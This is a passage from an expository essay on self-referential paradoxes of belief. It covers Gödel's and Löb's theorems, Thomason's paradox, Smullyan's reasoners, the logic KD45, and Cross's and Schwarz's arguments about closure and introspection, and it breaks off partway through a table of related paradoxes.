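Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the same result with provability in a theory T in place of belief. T must be consistent, include Peano arithmetic, and have axioms that a computer could list. By coding sentences and proofs as numbers, we can write an arithmetical formula Prov(x) that means "some number codes a proof in T of the sentence with code x". The arithmetical sentence ¬Prov⌜0 = 1⌝ then expresses the consistency of T.

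What Löb's proof needs from Prov are three facts, known as the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb provability conditions:

1. If T proves φ, then T proves Prov⌜φ⌝.
2. T proves Prov⌜φ → ψ⌝ → (Prov⌜φ⌝ → Prov⌜ψ⌝).
3. T proves Prov⌜φ⌝ → Prov⌜Prov⌜φ⌝⌝.

Condition 1 is introspection, condition 2 is belief in one's own closure, and condition 3 is belief in one's own introspection. Closure itself needs no separate condition, since the theorems of T include whatever follows from them.

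*The Unprovability of Consistency* explains why Peano arithmetic meets the conditions. For condition 1, if φ has a proof, some particular number codes it. Checking this is mechanical, so Peano arithmetic proves that the number codes a proof of φ, and hence that such a number exists. For condition 2, a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of ψ when ψ is added as the last line, and Peano arithmetic can prove that joining proofs in this way works. Condition 3 requires carrying out the argument for condition 1 inside Peano arithmetic, which takes about a dozen tedious pages. Robinson arithmetic is too weak to prove the theorem this way, although it was enough for Thomason's argument.

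With the conditions in place, the argument about believed consistency applies word for word. If T proves ¬Prov⌜0 = 1⌝, then T proves 0 = 1. So a consistent theory of this kind never proves its own consistency. (There are unusual theories that do prove their own consistency, but they fail one of the assumptions.)

Gödel's second theorem gives no reason to doubt that arithmetic is consistent. Smullyan scorns a popular writer who thought it meant that we can never know this. If a theory did prove its own consistency, the proof would be no more reassuring than a stranger's claim that he always tells the truth, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. Mathematicians can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, using methods that go beyond it.

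Gödel's second theorem mattered most for the programme of the mathematician David Hilbert, who hoped to justify powerful theories by proving their consistency in a much weaker and less doubtful one. If set theory cannot prove its own consistency, a weaker theory cannot prove set theory's consistency either, because set theory proves everything the weaker theory does.

Formulas other than the provability formula also meet the three conditions. *The Unprovability of Consistency* gives the example of the formula for "x is a sentence". For that formula, the theorem shows only that a consistent T does not prove "0 = 1 is not a sentence", which is unsurprising. Read as a belief predicate, the formula describes an agent that believes every sentence.

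### Trading self-trust for self-knowledge

The results below all assume that the agent believes arithmetic and that its beliefs are in fact closed and introspective. For Gödel's theorem, "proves" replaces "believes".

| Result | What the agent believes about its reliability | What it must believe about its reasoning | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomason | B⌜φ⌝ → φ, for every φ | Nothing | It believes every sentence |
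| Löb | B⌜φ⌝ → φ, for one chosen φ | That it is closed and introspective | It believes that φ |
| Löb, with 0 = 1 for φ | ¬B⌜0 = 1⌝ | That it is closed and introspective | It believes every sentence |
| Gödel's second theorem | ¬Prov⌜0 = 1⌝ | The same about provability, which Peano arithmetic proves | It proves every sentence |

Thomason assumes more self-trust and less self-knowledge, and Löb does the reverse. To see why one can replace the other, go back to λ, the sentence equivalent to ¬B⌜λ⌝. In both Thomason's proof and Ann's new argument, the agent has to reach the belief ¬B⌜λ⌝, and once it has done so the rest is the same. Thomason's agent gets there because it trusts itself about λ in particular. An agent that understands its own reasoning can work out that believing λ would lead it to believe 0 = 1:

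B⌜λ⌝ → B⌜0 = 1⌝.

After that, it only has to trust itself about 0 = 1.

Smullyan found intermediate cases. He calls a reasoner "peculiar" if, for some sentence p, it believes p and also believes that it does not believe p. That was Ann's condition just before she noticed what she believed. Suppose a reasoner believes some equivalence of the form p ↔ ¬Bp. Then:

| The reasoner | If it believes that | Then it is |
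|---|---|---|
| Is closed under deduction | it never believes a falsehood | peculiar |
| Is closed, and whenever it believes p → q, believes "if I believe p, I believe q" | it is never peculiar | peculiar |
| Is closed and introspective, and believes that it is closed | it is never peculiar | inconsistent |
| Is of type 4 | it is consistent | inconsistent |

The reasoner in each row of the table claims less for itself and understands itself better than the one in the row above, and every one of them has a problem.

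Whether the extra self-knowledge requires a further assumption depends on how we describe the agent. Suppose our theory of the agent includes closure and introspection as axioms, and we also accept necessitation, so that the agent believes whatever the theory proves. The agent then believes that it is closed and introspective, because the theory proves its own axioms. Anyone who accepts necessitation for such a theory has therefore already granted Löb's assumptions.

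### A consistent agent that believes it is consistent

Löb's assumptions are needed, however. If we replace believed soundness with believed consistency in Thomason's theorem and change nothing else, the theorem is false. The following agent is a counterexample.

We build up the agent's beliefs in stages, starting with the axioms of Q and the sentence ¬B⌜0 = 1⌝. At each later stage, we add B⌜φ⌝ for every φ already among the beliefs, and then everything that follows logically from the result. The union of these infinitely many stages is closed and introspective by construction, and it contains the agent's belief in its own consistency. It remains to show that the union does not contain 0 = 1.

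For this argument only, let B(x) mean "x is a sentence other than 0 = 1", and let the arithmetical symbols have their usual meanings. The axioms of Q are true, and so is ¬B⌜0 = 1⌝. If a belief φ is true on this reading, then φ is not the sentence 0 = 1, which is false, so B⌜φ⌝ is also true. Logical consequences of true sentences are true. So everything the agent believes is true on this reading, and therefore the agent does not believe 0 = 1.

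We can now drop the odd reading of B and go back to reading B⌜φ⌝ as "the agent believes φ". The agent's beliefs are all true on this reading too, including its belief that it is consistent. It believes neither λ nor ¬λ. If it believed λ, then λ would be true, and so the agent would not believe it. Hence it does not believe λ, which makes λ true and ¬λ false. Since the agent has no false beliefs, it does not believe ¬λ either.

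The agent does not believe that its beliefs are closed. One instance of that belief would be "If I believe 'if 0 = 0, then 0 = 1', and I believe 0 = 0, then I believe 0 = 1." This is false on the odd reading, since B holds of the first two sentences but not of the third. So the agent does not believe it, even though it is true of the agent.

This agent could believe in its own introspection without harm. Every sentence of the form B⌜φ⌝ → B⌜B⌜φ⌝⌝ is true on the odd reading, because B⌜φ⌝ is never the sentence 0 = 1, so we could have included all of these sentences at the start.

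An agent can also safely believe that it is closed and consistent, provided that it does not believe that it is introspective. The proof uses a series of readings of B. On the first, B means "follows from Q". On each later reading, B holds of exactly the sentences that were true on the reading before. B always holds of a closed and consistent set, so the axioms of Q, the closure principle and ¬B⌜0 = 1⌝ are true on every reading. If φ is true from some reading onwards, then B⌜φ⌝ is true from the next one onwards. The agent reaches each of its beliefs in finitely many steps, so each is true on all late enough readings. Since 0 = 1 is true on none, the agent never believes it. The sentence λ alternates between true and false, and "if I believe λ, then I believe that I believe λ" is false on every other reading, so the agent never believes that instance of introspection. Löb's proof therefore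 needs the agent to believe both that it is closed and that it is introspective.

In these examples B is a bare predicate whose meaning arithmetic does not constrain, which is why we could read it in such strange ways. Prov, however, is a long formula built from zero, successor, addition, multiplication and logical symbols, so its meaning is fixed once those symbols have their usual meanings. Peano arithmetic proves that provability, so defined, is closed and introspective. An agent that believes Peano arithmetic therefore believes both things about provability, whether or not it has ever thought about itself.

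The contrast can arise within a single agent, for example when the first construction starts from Peano arithmetic instead of Q. A computer could list the resulting beliefs, so there is an arithmetical formula P(x), built from the rules of the construction, that is true of exactly the sentences the agent believes. P meets the three provability conditions, so Gödel's theorem applies to it. The agent believes ¬B⌜0 = 1⌝ but does not believe ¬P⌜0 = 1⌝. B and P are true of the same sentences, but the agent does not believe that they are. Similarly, if Ann reads an accurate psychological report on "Patient 12" without realising that she is the patient, she can be sure that she is consistent and have no view about whether Patient 12 is.

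The harmless agent above would also become inconsistent if someone persuaded it, falsely, that believing in its own consistency was dangerous. Smullyan considers a reasoner who is afraid to believe in its own consistency, meaning that it believes "if I believe that I am consistent, I will be inconsistent". If the reasoner is closed and introspective, this fear is self-fulfilling. If it ever believes that it is consistent, it will notice that belief, conclude from its fear that it is inconsistent, and so contradict itself.

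### Modest reasoners and those who believe themselves inconsistent

Smullyan notes that, in general, nothing stops a reasoner of type 4 from believing in its own consistency, as long as it does not also accept an equivalence such as p ↔ ¬Bp. The problem arises when a native of the island tells the reasoner "You will never believe that I am a knight" and the reasoner still believes that all natives are knights or knaves.

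Modesty removes even this escape. A modest reasoner of type 4 also believes that it is modest, so it believes

B(Bp → p) → Bp

for every p. Smullyan calls such a reasoner type G. Logicians call the corresponding logic of provability GL, for Gödel and Löb. A reasoner of type G accepts self-referential equivalences without meeting any natives. Let c be the sentence "I am consistent". The reasoner believes that if it ever believed c it would be inconsistent, since it has followed the argument above about itself. It also believes that if it were inconsistent, it would believe everything, including c. Putting these together, it believes

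c ↔ ¬Bc,

or "I am consistent if and only if I don't believe that I am". The statement of its own consistency thus plays the part of λ.

Smullyan shows that a reasoner of type G can believe itself inconsistent and still be consistent. However, any reasoner that believes itself inconsistent has at least one false belief. If it is consistent, its belief that it is inconsistent is false, and if it is inconsistent, it believes 0 = 1.

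Arithmetic provides an example of a consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency. Suppose we add to Peano arithmetic the axiom "Peano arithmetic proves 0 = 1". If this led to a contradiction, Peano arithmetic would refute the new axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out (assuming, as nearly everyone does, that Peano arithmetic is consistent). So the enlarged theory is consistent, even though it proves that it is inconsistent. It proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, but for each particular number 0, 1, 2, ..., it also proves that this number does not. Smullyan compares this to holding a cheque marked "payable at some bank" in a universe with infinitely many banks, where every bank refuses the cheque but no finite number of refusals shows that it is worthless.

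Smullyan rules out this kind of error by requiring the reasoner to be stable, meaning that if it believes that it believes p, then it does believe p. If a stable reasoner believes that it is inconsistent, then it believes that it believes 0 = 1, so it does believe 0 = 1 and is inconsistent. A reasoner of type G that is both consistent and stable can therefore believe neither that it is consistent nor that it is inconsistent. Smullyan also proved that such reasoners exist by describing a machine that prints sentences about what it can print. Every sentence it prints is true, so it is consistent, but it never prints the sentence expressing its own consistency.

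### The standard logic of belief

The most widely used logic of belief is KD45. It treats belief as an operator, so in this subsection Bφ has no quotation marks. The letters and numbers in its name stand for four axioms:

- K: B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) (closure)
- D: ¬(Bφ ∧ B¬φ) (consistency)
- 4: Bφ → BBφ (positive introspection)
- 5: ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ (negative introspection: the agent is aware of what it does not believe)

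It also has the rule of necessitation. In its usual language KD45 is consistent. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows what happens when the language also contains self-referential sentences such as κ. With K, 4 and necessitation, Löb's theorem then holds for B, and a contradiction follows in a few lines:

1. ¬B(0 = 1) (from D, since a closed agent that believed 0 = 1 would have contradictory beliefs)
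2. B(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 (from 1)
3. B(B(0 = 1) → 0 = 1) (necessitation)
4. B(0 = 1) (Löb's theorem), which contradicts line 1.

The theorist asserted that the agent is consistent, and it followed by necessitation that the agent believes this, so the agent's confidence in itself did not have to be assumed. The result is also worse than Thomason's, because the theory describing the agent is contradictory, not only the agent's beliefs.

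Dropping axiom D removes the contradiction, but an agent that satisfies K, 4 and 5 and accepts a sentence like λ still believes everything. Such an agent meets all of Thomason's conditions because negative introspection (axiom 5) makes it believe "if I believe φ, then φ" for every φ. If the agent believes φ, it believes this conditional by logic. If it does not believe φ, then by axiom 5 it believes that it does not, and the conditional again follows by logic. *The Unprovability of Consistency* sets a related exercise, to show that adding axiom 5 to the logic of provability makes "0 = 1 is provable" a theorem. This is to be expected, since axiom 5 requires the agent to recognize every sentence it does not believe as one it does not believe, and a modest agent cannot do this for any sentence.

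The same reasoning explains how ordinary KD45 stays consistent. It has as a theorem

¬B(p ↔ ¬Bp),

so it rules out anyone's ever believing an equivalence of this kind. According to KD45, Smullyan's traveller could not go on believing the rules of the island after hearing "You will never believe that I am a knight". That is a strange thing for logic alone to settle about a traveller, but it is not contradictory. Once the agent believes arithmetic and B applies to names of sentences, the equivalence follows from things the agent already believes, and KD45 cannot forbid it.

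Ahrenbach finds the same problem in S4 and S5, the usual logics of knowledge, where the axiom that whatever is known is true makes the problem worse. Perlis (1986), in *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality*, had already concluded that modal logics with self-reference are no more secure than theories of sentences. A defender of KD45 can reply that modal logics don't have self-reference. Ahrenbach answers that people plainly understand sentences about their own beliefs, which seems right, and that logicians already allow self-reference when they add common knowledge to these systems. A fact is common knowledge in a group if it is true and everyone in the group knows that it is common knowledge, so the definition refers to itself.

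This second point is weaker than it looks. In the definition of common knowledge, the notion being defined never appears under a negation or in the "if" part of a conditional, and S5 with common knowledge added is known to be consistent. Löb's κ is equivalent to "if I believe κ, then φ", which has κ in the "if" part. A logic can allow the first kind of circular definition without the second, so the case against KD45 has to rest on what believers can say and understand, not on what game theorists have already put into their logics.

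## The premise that beliefs are closed under deduction

*Logical omniscience* means believing all the consequences of one's beliefs. Real people fail this condition more obviously than they fail Thomason's others, which might suggest that the paradox is a problem only for ideal believers, who don't exist.

Thomason's proof does fail without closure. But similar problems return once the agent has views about what follows from its beliefs.

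### A believer who never draws the conclusion

Suppose an agent believes exactly the sentences on a certain list. The list starts with Q (written as one sentence), every logically valid sentence, and every sentence of the form B⌜φ⌝ → φ. We then add B⌜φ⌝ for each φ already on the list, and repeat this step forever without applying any rule of inference. The agent believes Q and meets all of Thomason's conditions except condition 4, which would require it to believe ψ whenever it believes φ and φ → ψ.

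All this agent's beliefs are true. Q is true, and so are the valid sentences. B⌜φ⌝ is on the list only if φ is, in which case the agent believes φ and B⌜φ⌝ is true. That leaves the conditionals B⌜φ⌝ → φ. If the agent does not believe φ, the conditional is true because its antecedent is false. Otherwise, it is true as long as φ is. If φ is itself a conditional of this kind, we repeat the argument for φ, which is a shorter sentence. This cannot go on forever, so we eventually reach a sentence that we already know is true.

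An agent with no false beliefs cannot believe λ, so this one does not. The agent believes lines 1 and 2 of Thomason's proof, Q and Q → (λ ↔ ¬B⌜λ⌝), but does not believe line 3.

This agent knows every logical truth but never uses one. An agent that reasons better can also avoid the paradox. We can add all the theorems of Q to the original list, along with the sentence ¬B⌜λ⌝. The agent then has everything up to line 5. λ is still not on the list, since Q does not prove it and it does not have the form of any of the other sentences. So ¬B⌜λ⌝ is true, and the argument above shows that the other beliefs are true as well. This second agent believes "λ if and only if I do not believe λ" and "I do not believe λ", but not λ.

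The missing inference is valid and its premises are true. But if the agent drew it, λ would become false, and so would "I do not believe λ" and "if I believe λ, then λ". The agent has only true beliefs because it does not draw this one very easy inference.

The usual reasons for denying closure do not explain why it should fail here. People lack the time and memory to work through long proofs. Any long proof is a chain of simple steps, so a thinker who misses the conclusion must miss a simple step, but usually because they never got that far. Here the agent can have both premises in front of it. Salmon (1989), in *Illogical Belief*, separates a normative principle about what someone who sees that a conclusion follows would be justified in believing from a descriptive principle about what they will in fact believe. Human limitations are a good reason to doubt that people always draw the conclusion,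 but a much worse reason to deny that someone who sees that λ follows should either accept it or give up one of the premises.

The knower paradox requires even less closure. De Vos and colleagues point out that Kaplan and Montague assumed closure for only one inference, from "if A knows ¬D, then ¬D" to ¬D. To deny this assumption is to deny that A can learn that conclusion from the proof. In the blog post *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, Schwarz (2025) considers this the easiest way to block the paradox, because he takes it to be part of the concept of knowledge that whatever is known is true. But he must still accept that someone can go through a correct proof from premises they know without coming to know the conclusion.

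de Vos and colleagues judge solutions to the knower paradox by criteria from the philosopher Susan Haack. A solution should give a reason for rejecting a premise that does not depend on the paradox. It should also leave useful reasoning intact and deal with closely related paradoxes. Denying closure does poorly here. We have an independent reason to deny that people believe every consequence of their beliefs, but none to deny that they can take this particular step. A closely related paradox also survives.

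### Cross's theorem

In *A Theorem Concerning Syntactical Treatments Of Nonidealized Belief* (2001), the philosopher Charles Cross proved a result similar to Thomason's without assuming that belief is closed under deduction or ideal in any other way. A companion paper, *The Paradox of the Knower without Epistemic Closure* (2001), does the same for knowledge. Its paradox concerns "knowledge-plus", which covers whatever is derivable from something the agent knows, so an agent can have knowledge-plus of a theorem without ever having thought about it.

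The same device works for belief. The following proof is a reconstruction based on it, and Cross's own premises may differ. Define

F(x): for some y, the agent believes y, and x follows logically from y.

By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence μ for which Q proves μ ↔ ¬F⌜μ⌝. In effect, μ means "this sentence does not follow from anything I believe". Now let A be the single sentence

Q ∧ (F⌜μ⌝ → μ).

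So A combines arithmetic with the claim that if μ follows from something the agent believes, then μ is true. The proof has four steps.

1. A entails ¬F⌜μ⌝, and therefore μ. (If F⌜μ⌝ were true, A would give μ, and μ is equivalent to ¬F⌜μ⌝.)
2. Q proves that μ follows from A. (Step 1 is a particular proof, so it has a code, and checking it is mechanical.)
3. A and B⌜A⌝ together entail F⌜μ⌝. (According to B⌜A⌝ the agent believes A, and by step 2 μ follows from A.)
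4. A and B⌜A⌝ therefore contradict each other.

So no agent can consistently believe both A and "I believe A". This holds however well the agent reasons, whether or not it notices its other beliefs, and even if it has no others. The proof also shows that if the agent believes A, then A is false, because B⌜A⌝ is true. Since Q is true, the false part of A is "if μ follows from something I believe, then μ".

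This proof replaces closure with a belief about consequences. Thomason's agent believes "if I believe φ, then φ is true" and draws conclusions from its beliefs. The agent in this proof need not draw any conclusions, but it believes "if φ follows from something I believe, then φ is true". The two unclosed believers described earlier have every belief of the form "if I believe φ, then φ is true". If either of them added A to its beliefs, introspection would add B⌜A⌝, and its beliefs would be inconsistent.

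It is hard to see why anyone would accept the first kind of belief and reject the second, since whatever follows from a truth is true. The unclosed believers can do so because their self-trust consists of separate conditionals, one for each sentence. If a particular belief φ entails μ, the conditional for φ gives "if I believe φ, then μ". But F⌜μ⌝ says only that some belief entails μ, and no single conditional covers all of the agent's beliefs. To cover them all, the agent would need to believe something like "everything I believe is true", which requires a truth predicate and so raises Tarski's problem as well. The unclosed believers avoid trouble partly because they cannot express what most people mean when they say they trust their beliefs.

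Cross corrected the companion paper in 2012. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, the paradox also requires derivability to be transitive. This means that for any three sentences, if the second is derivable from the first and the third from the second, then the third is derivable from the first. The assumption is probably needed because knowledge-plus of a premise means only that the premise follows from some known sentence, without specifying which. To show that the agent also has knowledge-plus of the conclusion, we have to join the derivation of the premise from that unspecified sentence to the derivation of the conclusion from the premise. The proof above doesn't need this step because the agent believes A itself.

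Cross maintains that his reply to an argument against closure still holds after the correction. If people whose knowledge isn't closed still face the paradox, the paradox is no reason to give up closure. But de Vos and colleagues mention a continuing debate over Uzquiano's objection to one of Cross's assumptions.

### Schwarz on what follows from one's beliefs

Schwarz argues that even an agent cautious enough not to believe A cannot believe that its beliefs are consistent. He is criticizing an argument that the philosopher J. R. Lucas gave in 1961 to show that the human mind can do more than any computer. Lucas argued that if a computer could list all the mathematical sentences I accept, Gödel's first theorem would provide a true sentence that does not follow from them. But I can see that the sentence is true by going through Gödel's reasoning, so I do accept it. Schwarz objects that this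 assumes we can reason coherently about our own mathematical beliefs.

He defines a predicate BC, where BC⌜φ⌝ means that Peano arithmetic proves φ from finitely many sentences that the agent believes. Let B* be the set of all such φ. B* is closed under deduction by definition, even if the agent has only a handful of beliefs. The sentence ¬BC⌜0 = 1⌝ expresses that the agent's beliefs are consistent with Peano arithmetic. If BC meets the three provability conditions required for Löb's proof, a consistent B* cannot contain this sentence, so the agent cannot believe it either.

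Two of the conditions hold for almost the same reasons as for provability in Peano arithmetic. The agent's beliefs are just extra premises, which a proof need not use, and the premises of two proofs can be combined.

The remaining condition is BC⌜φ⌝ → BC⌜BC⌜φ⌝⌝. Schwarz derives it from positive introspection as follows.

1. Suppose BC⌜φ⌝. Then φ follows from some beliefs ψ₁, …, ψₙ.
2. By introspection, the agent also believes B⌜ψ₁⌝, …, B⌜ψₙ⌝.
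3. Peano arithmetic can verify the particular proof that leads from ψ₁, …, ψₙ to φ.
4. So from B⌜ψ₁⌝, …, B⌜ψₙ⌝, Peano arithmetic can derive that φ follows from things the agent believes, which is BC⌜φ⌝.
5. BC⌜φ⌝ therefore follows from things the agent believes, which is BC⌜BC⌜φ⌝⌝.

Schwarz concludes that nobody who is aware of their own beliefs can, without inconsistency, take those beliefs to be consistent.

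This conclusion is too strong. Schwarz's derivation takes place in PA+, his name for Peano arithmetic plus the principle that the agent is introspective. But Löb's proof uses the agent's own beliefs and what follows from them, so the last condition has to belong to B*. B* contains Peano arithmetic, but it need not contain the principle that PA+ adds. The condition belongs to B* only if the agent believes that it is introspective, or at least has beliefs from which this follows. The agent must also actually be introspective, because the first condition has to hold for everything in B*, not just for the theorems of Peano arithmetic.

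An example shows that actual introspection is not enough. Suppose an agent starts with the axioms of Peano arithmetic and ¬BC⌜0 = 1⌝. At each later stage, it adds B⌜φ⌝ for every φ it believed at the stage before, and its beliefs are everything it reaches in this way. This agent is introspective and believes that its beliefs are consistent. To show that they are, we use a series of readings of B, with the arithmetical symbols keeping their usual meanings:

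- First read B as true of nothing. The starting beliefs are all true on this reading, because Peano arithmetic alone does not prove 0 = 1. So the starting beliefs are consistent.
- Now read B as true of exactly the starting beliefs. We have just seen that they are consistent, so ¬BC⌜0 = 1⌝ is true on this reading too. Every sentence B⌜φ⌝ added at the next stage is also true. So the beliefs at that stage are consistent.
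- The same reasoning takes us from each stage to the next. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many beliefs, all of which the agent would have by some stage. So the agent's beliefs as a whole are consistent.

Schwarz's definition therefore removes one of Löb's two assumptions about self-knowledge. The agent no longer needs a separate belief that it is closed, because Peano arithmetic proves that BC is closed. It still needs to believe that it is introspective. If it does, his argument works even for agents who draw very few of the conclusions available to them.

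Schwarz also argues that introspection is unnecessary if a computer could list the agent's beliefs. In that case, he says, BC⌜φ⌝ amounts to the claim that some number passes a mechanical test, and Peano arithmetic proves every true claim of this kind. This is right if "the agent believes" in the definition of BC abbreviates an arithmetical description of the program that lists the beliefs. The result is then Gödel's second theorem applied to B*. But the argument fails if B is a bare predicate. A computer could list the beliefs of the agent in the example, and that agent can still consistently believe ¬BC⌜0 = 1⌝ because it doesn't know which program produces its beliefs.

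### Is believing ¬BC⌜0 = 1⌝ the same as believing oneself consistent?

In April 2026 a commenter on Schwarz's post found a different gap. Suppose my only mathematical belief is that 0 = 0, and I also believe that my mathematical beliefs are consistent. This second belief is about me, so it is not a mathematical belief. The set of mathematical sentences I believe then contains "0 = 0" but not ¬BC⌜0 = 1⌝, even though I believe that my mathematical beliefs are consistent. So even if nobody can consistently believe the sentence ¬BC⌜0 = 1⌝, it does not follow that nobody can consistently believe that their beliefs are consistent. Schwarz could add the premise that anyone who believes their beliefs are consistent also believes that sentence, but the commenter doubts that premise.

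The commenter also gave an argument, which he called "handwavy", that he does not believe ¬BC⌜0 = 1⌝ at all. He has finitely many arithmetical beliefs, with codes n₁, …, nₖ. The obvious way to define B(n) in arithmetic is "n = n₁ or n = n₂ or … or n = nₖ". Written out with this definition, ¬BC⌜0 = 1⌝ contains a numeral for each of these codes. The code of a piece of text is normally much larger than any number whose numeral appears in it. So the code of ¬BC⌜0 = 1⌝ is larger than all of n₁, …, nₖ, and the sentence is not one of his beliefs. He allowed that a more efficient coding might avoid this, if the list of codes could also be compressed enough.

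Schwarz conceded on 19 April that his argument had a gap. He still suspected that there was a real paradox but was unsure how to develop it. He already found it odd that B* cannot contain ¬BC⌜0 = 1⌝, and the commenter agreed that this was surprising.

The argument about codes depends on spelling out B as a list. If B is a bare predicate meaning "I believe", the numerals never appear, and ¬BC⌜0 = 1⌝ is much closer to what a person would mean by "my beliefs are consistent". But Schwarz's proof then works only if the agent also believes that it is introspective. If B is spelled out as an arithmetical description of what the agent believes, the proof doesn't need that belief, but the agent may not recognise the description as about itself. Schwarz's argument is strongest against a logician who, though still much more ordinary than Thomason's ideal believer, uses B for all their beliefs, including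 those about themselves, accepts ¬BC⌜0 = 1⌝ as a translation of "my beliefs are consistent", and believes that they are introspective.

### What remains for a limited reasoner

The self-referential sentence might be too complicated for a limited reasoner to believe. The same commenter suggested this about the knower paradox, estimating that the sentence would take up to a dozen lines in a language for talking about strings of symbols, and more in arithmetic. Schwarz replied that a theorem about polynomial equations yields a version that is a single such equation. This reply assumes that a computer could list what the person knows, because the theorem covers only sets that can be listed that way. Schwarz also pointed out that the paradox would return for more intelligent agents, which the commenter had already accepted. The sentence on Ann's card has only nine words, and she understands it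 easily.

Limits on time and memory don't help much either. Thomason's agent reaches contradictory beliefs after five applications of closure, so a limit that prevented this would also prevent most useful reasoning. Being careful about what B means can help. Bolander's robot stores some sentences and can derive others from them. If B means "is in my store", the robot can consistently believe of each sentence that if it is in the store, it is true, provided that the robot never adds λ to the store. If B means "follows from what is in my store", closure holds by definition. The robot can then meet Thomason's other conditions and accept arithmetic only if its store is inconsistent, however slowly it reasons.

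Giving up closure does make inconsistency less harmful. Thomason's agent believes every sentence because it draws every conclusion from its contradictory beliefs. An agent that believes A and "I believe A" also has inconsistent beliefs, but it may never derive anything absurd from them. It can have sensible opinions about the weather and the Moon, and if it notices the contradiction, it can give up A. Most people probably have some inconsistent beliefs and manage well enough.

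## The premise of introspection

Thomason's proof uses positive introspection only at line 7, where the agent goes from believing λ to believing that it believes λ. By then it already believes both λ and "I do not believe λ". An agent without positive introspection is therefore still wrong about whether it believes λ, but it may never form the contradicting belief that it does.

### Do we know what we believe?

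Positive introspection concerns only the beliefs an agent has. In *Doxastic Logic*, Caie notes that logicians typically assume an ideal believer is also aware of which beliefs it lacks, as in KD45. He doubts that there is a real question about which logic ideal belief obeys, because different principles describe different idealisations and we can choose the one that suits our purpose. The claim that every possible believer must satisfy these principles is bolder and more controversial.

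One argument for introspection starts from how people answer questions about their beliefs. Neta's *The Puzzle of Transparency* quotes the philosopher Gareth Evans, who says that if he were asked whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he would look at the same facts as if he were asked whether there will be one. If Ann can answer the question about the world, she can answer the question about her belief without further evidence. Richard Moran argues that someone who could not do this would be less than fully rational.

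Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, objects that considering the question may create a belief instead of revealing one. If Ann has never thought about whether there will be a third world war, considering it may tell her what she believes now but not what she believed a minute ago. Gertler also denies that the method gives knowledge of dispositional beliefs, the ones we hold without having them in mind. Sometimes we do look inward, as in Gertler's example of someone who concludes that they believe a war is coming because they remember sincerely telling a friend so that morning.

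These objections have less force against ideal belief. If Ann's answer only makes explicit what she already accepted, she was committed to it before anyone asked. If she weighs the evidence afresh, she may acquire a new commitment, but introspection does not require her to have known about it beforehand.

In *Iterated Attitudes* (1998), Williamson sees several good objections to the corresponding principle for knowledge, that whoever knows something knows that they know it, though restricted versions may hold for idealised knowers. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he argues that we are not always in a position to know our own mental states. His example is someone who feels cold at dawn and gradually warms up, but the argument can be adapted to belief.

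Suppose Ann believes in the morning that a parcel will come today. Her confidence fades so slowly that she cannot tell one second from the next, and by evening she no longer believes it. Suppose also that whenever she believes it, she knows that she does. Knowledge has to be reliable, so if she knows at one moment that she believes the parcel will come, she must still believe it a second later. Otherwise her nearly identical judgement a second later would be wrong, and she would have been right the first time only by luck. But if she still believes it, she also knows that she does, so she believes it a second after that, and so on until evening. This contradicts the assumption that she no longer believes it by evening, so at some moment she must believe that the parcel will come without knowing that she believes it.

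This argument does not refute Thomason's premise, because the premise requires only belief. Ann could go on believing that she believes in the parcel up to the last moment at which she does, even if she is right partly by luck. The case of λ also differs from the parcel because the agent has deduced λ in a few steps from things it firmly accepts, so its belief in λ need not be borderline. Someone who wants to block line 7 needs a reason for introspection to fail there.

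A better-founded restriction concerns how the agent thinks of itself. Williamson imagines that he has a hole in his pocket and doesn't know it. He may know that it is sunny, and know that he knows this, without knowing that the man with a hole in his pocket knows it is sunny. Introspection is plausible only if B means what the agent would express by "I believe", and λ must then use B in the same sense.

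### The conceited reasoner

Smullyan calls a reasoner with believed soundness *conceited*. In *Forever Undecided*, a native of the island of knights and knaves tells such a reasoner, "You will never believe that I am a knight." The reasoner thinks:

"Suppose he is a knave. Then what he said is false, so I will believe that he is a knight. But I am never wrong, so he would have to be a knight. He can't be both, so he is a knight."

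The reasoner now believes that the native is a knight. This belief makes the native's statement false, so the native is a knave. If the reasoner had been less sure of himself, nothing would have led him to that belief.

Smullyan shows that the reasoner is wrong about something as long as he believes the island's rules, even if the rules are false. Some natives might be neither knights nor knaves, for example, and whether this one is a knight might not depend on what he said. Once the reasoner decides that the native is a knight, he infers that the native spoke truly, and so that he himself does not believe the native is a knight. But he does believe it, which makes him peculiar in Smullyan's terms.

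An agent that accepts arithmetic makes both errors about λ, and its belief "if I believe λ, then λ" is also false. Smullyan points out that the reasoner is wrong about the proposition on which he thought himself reliable.

The agent can nevertheless be consistent. Suppose it believes Q, every sentence of the form B⌜φ⌝ → φ, and whatever follows from these by logic, and nothing else. If the arithmetical symbols have their usual meanings and B is true of nothing, then the axioms of Q are true, and so is every conditional B⌜φ⌝ → φ, because its antecedent is false. Everything that follows from them is also true, so the agent does not believe 0 = 1.

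On this reading, every sentence of the form B⌜φ⌝ is false. The agent therefore never believes that it believes a sentence, which is a severe failure of introspection. We can repair much of this failure by adding B⌜φ⌝ for every theorem φ of Q that does not contain B, and reading B as true of exactly those theorems. All the beliefs are then true again, so the enlarged set is also consistent, and its purely arithmetical members are still just the theorems of Q. This agent is aware of all its beliefs about numbers, but it cannot be aware of believing λ, because it believes that it does not believe λ.

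Introspection about λ would turn the error into an inconsistency, as it does for any closed reasoner who is peculiar.

Giving up introspection is therefore a poor way to save an ideal believer. As an earlier example showed, a closed and introspective agent can believe arithmetic and its own consistency and have no false beliefs. But a closed agent that believes arithmetic and its own soundness has at least three false beliefs, including one about its own soundness, whether or not it is introspective.

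### Paradoxes about what one does not believe

Principles other than believed soundness also lead to paradox. *Two paradoxes of belief* (2017), a post by the philosopher Roy Cook on Oxford University Press's blog, gives two paradoxes about being right about which beliefs one lacks. A third, the believer paradox, comes from *The Knower Paradox in the Light of Provability Interpretations of Modal Logic* (Égré, 2005). All three assume arithmetic, closure and necessitation, and each adds one principle about the agent's access to its own beliefs.

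| Paradox | Added principle | In symbols | Assumes consistency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook's first | If the agent believes that it does not believe φ, it does not believe φ. | B⌜¬B⌜φ⌝⌝ → ¬B⌜φ⌝ | No |
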